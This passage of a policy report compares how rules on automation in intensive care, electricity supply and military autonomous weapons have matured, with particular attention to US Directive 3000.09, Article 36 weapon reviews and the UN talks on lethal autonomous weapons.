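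The results from experts are a good reason not to apply the students' results directly to a control room, but they do not show that experts avoid the problems seen in students. Only one of the five experiments measured how well experts took over after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a small experiment can easily miss one. Real accidents, such as those in Ohio and Iraq, suggest that professionals also rely too much on machines.

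David Kaber, whose article started this debate in 2018, accepts that the scales predict performance poorly but wants to keep and improve them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he recommends scales that describe in detail how people respond at each level of automation. Designers would use a simple scale for the first concept and add other methods as the design matures. He also warns that drivers may lose the skill to handle moderately difficult hazards before cars can handle them automatically.

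Sheridan, who helped to invent the ten levels, is more pessimistic. He doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science, and expects it to remain a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. That seems about right for complex systems. A scale is still convenient for describing what a machine does, but designers have to test operators on the actual equipment to learn how they will cope.

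### Ethics as a question of reliability

Many people would reject a purely numerical rule because they think a human should always make the final decision about life and death. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, question this view, asking whether it is right to let a person overrule a machine that makes fewer mistakes. They add that people also shape a machine's decisions by choosing its criteria, training data and settings.

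Söffker and Shyshova support the argument with an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure. People working alone had an error rate of about 22%. The rate was about 20% when the AI marked objects first and a person checked them, and about 30% when the person judged first and the AI prompted a second look. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two team results.) The AI alone had a reported error rate of 11.3%, the lowest of the four.

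The comparison with the AI is unfair because the two error figures measure different things. For people, the experiment measured the share of decisions that were wrong. The AI's 11.3% is 100% minus its mean average precision, a standard image-recognition score that combines missed objects and false detections over many settings. Other results from the same experiment favour the people. When the person judged first and the AI's correction prevailed, the final answer was wrong in 574 of 743 cases. When the person's correction prevailed, it was right in 468 of 667.

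The argument does not depend on this experiment, and for some machines it is convincing. Few people would want a doctor to approve each shock from an implanted defibrillator for the sake of human dignity. But an error rate is meaningful only if people agree on what counts as an error. Whether a heart rhythm is fatal and which section of a line has a fault are questions of fact. Whether to black out a town because of a forecast depends on how to weigh residents' safety during an outage against the risk of a fire. A machine could apply the chosen weights very reliably, but somebody would still have to choose them and answer for the choice.

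## Civilian and military rules compared

Outside bodies write and check many of the rules for ventilators and power lines, while armed forces mostly write their own rules for autonomous weapons and check their own compliance. Civilian rules are not necessarily more mature as a result. Armed forces have run automatic air defences for decades, and the United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, well before the European Union had any law on AI.

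### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

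Neither definition depends on AI. Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers designed decades ago, is autonomous in this sense. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not cover protective relays.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a weapon that searches a town need different levels of human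 judgment, but the vagueness also makes it hard to prove that any weapon breaks the rule.

The other requirements are more specific:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask the operator.
- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
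- Engineers must retest the software after changes, and show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
- The armed services must certify that operators have been trained.

The requirement for clear controls addresses the kind of confusion that led Patriot to shoot down a US Navy jet in 2003.

The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves minimum standards of risk and reliability to further work by the Pentagon's research office. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the directive for having no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require tests of the AI's robustness, but they have no published pass mark.

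Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. They check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. The reviewers and the members of the working group that advises them all work for the government.

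### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking objects
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal means such as jamming against objects.

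The exemption for defending bases and ships applies only to attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It makes sense for missiles, since they carry no people and a delay can kill a crew. But the exemption depends on what the designers intend the weapon to attack, and the main danger is that the weapon misidentifies its target, as Patriot did in 2003. A Patriot defending a base would probably be exempt. Exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements on testing, controls, training and legal review.

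The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the meaning of a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Tan describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets, or whether the commander is responsible if a drone attacks the wrong one.

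The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the waiver in the 2012 version also covered testing, which left only the legal review as an unconditional requirement. The 2023 waiver looks narrower because it does not mention the separate section that contains the testing duties.

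It is not clear whether the senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found no weapon known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. Tan found no reports as of July 2026 that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

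### Changes to American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews could be an improvement, but the order's stated purpose is to keep up with advances in AI, and it is unclear whether the reviews will also take account of failures. Some Democrats in Congress worry that the rewrite will weaken safety rules.

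CSIS also wants the new definition to cover the whole chain of software from detection to attack. This is sensible because the directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover a program that proposes targets to a commander, even if the commander approves nearly all of them.

Congress has considered turning some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most useful part, because near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anybody. The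 House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

The same year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill gives that office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. If the cut leaves too few people to run the tests, stricter testing rules will achieve little.

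Other changes were intended to get weapons into service faster. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Liang describes the Pentagon's response as coercive and unprecedented. In November, a memo was meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Another memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

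### The duty to review new weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but many states must review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of people in war, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own rules.

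Firlej and Taeihagh list three questions that reviewers ask:

1. Does a treaty or customary law ban the weapon?
2. Does it by nature cause unnecessary suffering in its normal use?
3. Is it by nature indiscriminate in its normal use?

The reviewer can approve the weapon, restrict its use, or require changes and another review. For instance, the reviewer might allow an autonomous gun at sea, where few civilians are nearby, but forbid it in a port.

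These questions work best for a weapon whose effects are stable, such as a new type of bullet. The legality of an autonomous weapon depends much more on where and how people use it. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Firlej and Taeihagh thought it very unlikely that a machine could make such judgements with 2020 technology. A weapon that keeps learning after its review is also a problem, because soldiers end up using a version that the reviewers did not examine.

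Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results. This is a much weaker check than the one on a ventilator, which an outside regulator or independent body must assess before a company can sell it.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. There is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write that China supported a ban in 2018, but with criteria so implausible that it would have covered almost nothing.

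The UN's expert group has also moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the American wording. States may find the new term easier to accept, partly because it commits them to less.

The talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Russia could block negotiations because the convention works by consensus.

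Governments have therefore not yet decided whether there will be binding rules. Because any one government can block the text, it may also end up as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### Human control in weapons and in cars

A stricter written policy does not always lead to more human control. Firlej and Taeihagh compared American policies on weapons and self-driving cars, using documents from 2012 to 2018. The Pentagon's directive required human judgement, while the Department of Transportation announced that it would "no longer assume" that a driver is human. However, the department's guidance was voluntary, and states could still require a safety driver.

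Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two ways of keeping control of a machine. With direct control, a person can approve an action or step in while the machine is running. With indirect control, people design and test the machine thoroughly enough beforehand to trust it to act alone. The Pentagon used both, but it had no specific guidelines on when an operator should override a weapon. It could also waive the direct control requirement in an emergency. The transport department relied mainly on indirect control and expected to need safety drivers less over time.

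The two policies were more similar in practice than they sound, because both relied heavily on testing. They differed mainly in their aims. A self-driving car is meant to remove the driver, which can save lives if the car drives better than a person. With a weapon, many people want a human to make the decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

American diplomats have made a good argument against relying on direct control alone, which is that an operator who approves each strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that commanders should set the goal and the limits and leave the execution to the machine, much as officers do with trusted subordinates. This would suit fast air defence. But this approach works among soldiers because they share an understanding of what the commander wants, and Hepworth and colleagues give mixed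 answers on whether machines can meet the principles of this kind of command.

### Six signs of mature rules

The table compares the fields on six signs of mature rules, all of which anyone can check. Mature rules set binding technical standards, require approval before use, produce data on outcomes, make people report incidents, name a responsible party, and change after failures. A sign is rated "strong" if it is routinely present, "partial" if it has large gaps, and "weak" if it is mostly missing or secret. The military column rates the United States, which publishes more than most countries.

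| Sign | Intensive care | Electricity supply | Military autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding technical standards | Partial: device law is binding, but the FDA's detailed guidance on closed-loop control is not | Strong: grid rules set voltages, frequencies and times | Partial: the directive is binding within the Pentagon but sets no error rate |
| Approval before use | Strong: a regulator or independent body generally assesses the device before sale | Partial: regulators approve safety plans, but utilities choose most of their own settings and software | Partial: all these weapons need a legal review, but many are exempt from the senior review |
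| Outcome data | Strong: there are randomised trials, though they are poor at finding rare harms | Strong: utilities report outages and fires, though seldom what happened to vulnerable customers | Weak: there are a few wartime counts and no regular figures |
| Incident reporting | Strong: manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, though trials often leave out adverse events | Strong: PG&E must report on every shutoff, and a European panel published its findings on the Iberian blackout | Partial: there are inquiries into some shootdowns but no public record of near misses |
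| Named responsible party | Partial: the division is clear for targets and limits, but not for a dose that a clinician confirms | Partial: PG&E names an officer for each shutoff, but the companies in Spain blame one another | Partial: commanders and approving officials are identifiable, but nobody faced discipline for Flight 655 |
| Rules revised after failures | Partial: regulators can recall devices, but standards and guidance change slowly | Strong: Victoria changed its rules after the 2009 fires, and Spain did within seven weeks of the blackout | Partial: commanders restricted Patriot after 2003, but crews kept making similar mistakes |

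Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because some signs matter more than others. Rules that look mature can also fail. Spain had detailed voltage rules in April 2025, but several generators did not follow them.

Electricity supply does well partly because its failures, such as blackouts and deadly bushfires, are public, so politicians have to respond to them. When a weapon nearly shoots down a friendly aircraft, the incident may be recorded only in a classified report.

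### Why military rules are different

Deaths caused by the machine are a simple measure of failure for ventilators but not for weapons, because a weapon that kills somebody may have done exactly what its commander wanted. Military regulators have to find out whom the weapon killed and whether the attack was lawful, often in a place their own side does not control. The directive is meant to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, and explicitly not to minimise risk by never attacking. Defibrillators involve the same trade-off, since failing to act also kills, but it is much harder to measure for weapons.

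Test results go out of date when an adversary adapts. A tree that falls on a power line has not adapted to the limits of the relay protecting it, but an enemy can study a weapon and use jamming, decoys or false signals to exploit its weaknesses. If a restoration program makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 faults, engineers can expect about the same from the next 1,000, provided that the network stays similar. The same record in 1,000 weapon tests would not justify that expectation if the enemy then changed tactics.

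Military systems need more secrecy because an enemy could exploit the details. PG&E can publish the wind speed at which it considers a shutoff because doing so does not change the weather. If the Army published exactly how Patriot recognises a missile, an enemy could build one that looks like an airliner. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment. Independent checks are still possible, because inspectors with security clearance could examine the tests and publish a verdict without the details.

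Realistic tests are also rare. In one year, five American utilities used their restoration software 266 times on real faults. By Hawley's count, Patriot had only 11 engagements in the whole of the 2003 Iraq War, two of them against friendly aircraft. If the engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share against friendly aircraft is about 2% to 52%. Exercises can add cases, but crews often know roughly what to expect, and nobody can send a real airliner towards a live battery. Firlej and Taeihagh cite a 2013 Pentagon plan that found existing test ranges adequate only for systems with very limited autonomy.

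Civilian equipment can also behave differently in war. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot moved from a civilian to a military hospital, where the data link may be slow or keep dropping out. A successful civilian trial would not show that the robot was safe there.

Rivalry between states may be the hardest of these problems to solve. When a utility makes an operator approve each switching plan, customers wait a few more minutes for power, but an army that requires approval for each shot may lose the battle if its enemy does not. Each side therefore has a reason to automate, even if both would be safer with a limit. Such a limit is also hard to verify because, as with drug pumps, the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop can be a single approval step in the software, which an inspector cannot see from outside a launcher.

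Some rules are still useful despite military rivalry. An army that shoots down its own aircraft loses pilots and its allies' trust, so good testing and clear controls are in its own interest.

### Are civilian rules more mature?

The answer depends on whether the machine follows fixed rules or has learned from data.

| | Fixed automation | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Approval before sale, trials and an international standard for controllers | The same approval, but less detailed FDA guidance, and AI Act duties only from August 2028 |
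| Electricity supply | Detailed grid rules and decades of public results | AI Act duties only from December 2027, with guidelines still in draft |
| Military autonomy | Decades of use, with few public results | A directive that already applies, with general testing requirements and no public record of approvals |

The claim is correct for fixed automation. Armed forces have as much experience as utilities, but experience helps only if somebody learns from it. Patriot's identification system, for instance, had performed poorly in exercises before the 2003 war, and nobody had fixed it. Utilities also ignore problems, but a regulator or a court can force them to change.

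No field has mature rules for learned systems. Hospitals are probably in the best position, because a drug pump that followed a learned policy would need approval before sale, like any other pump. Regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for.

Civilian rules compare less well with military ones in electricity supply. A European utility could install a learned controller in 2026 and let it switch lines by itself before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, although ordinary grid and workplace safety rules would still cover it. An American weapon that could choose its targets by itself would need two senior reviews, unless it was exempt or had a waiver. On paper, the military rules are ahead here, because the Pentagon's directive regulates autonomy directly and is already in force.

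This lead matters less than it seems as long as nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the reviews are strict. The Pentagon could show that they are by publishing how many weapons it reviews each year, how many it rejects or sends back for changes, and how many waivers it grants. These figures wouldn't reveal how any weapon works.
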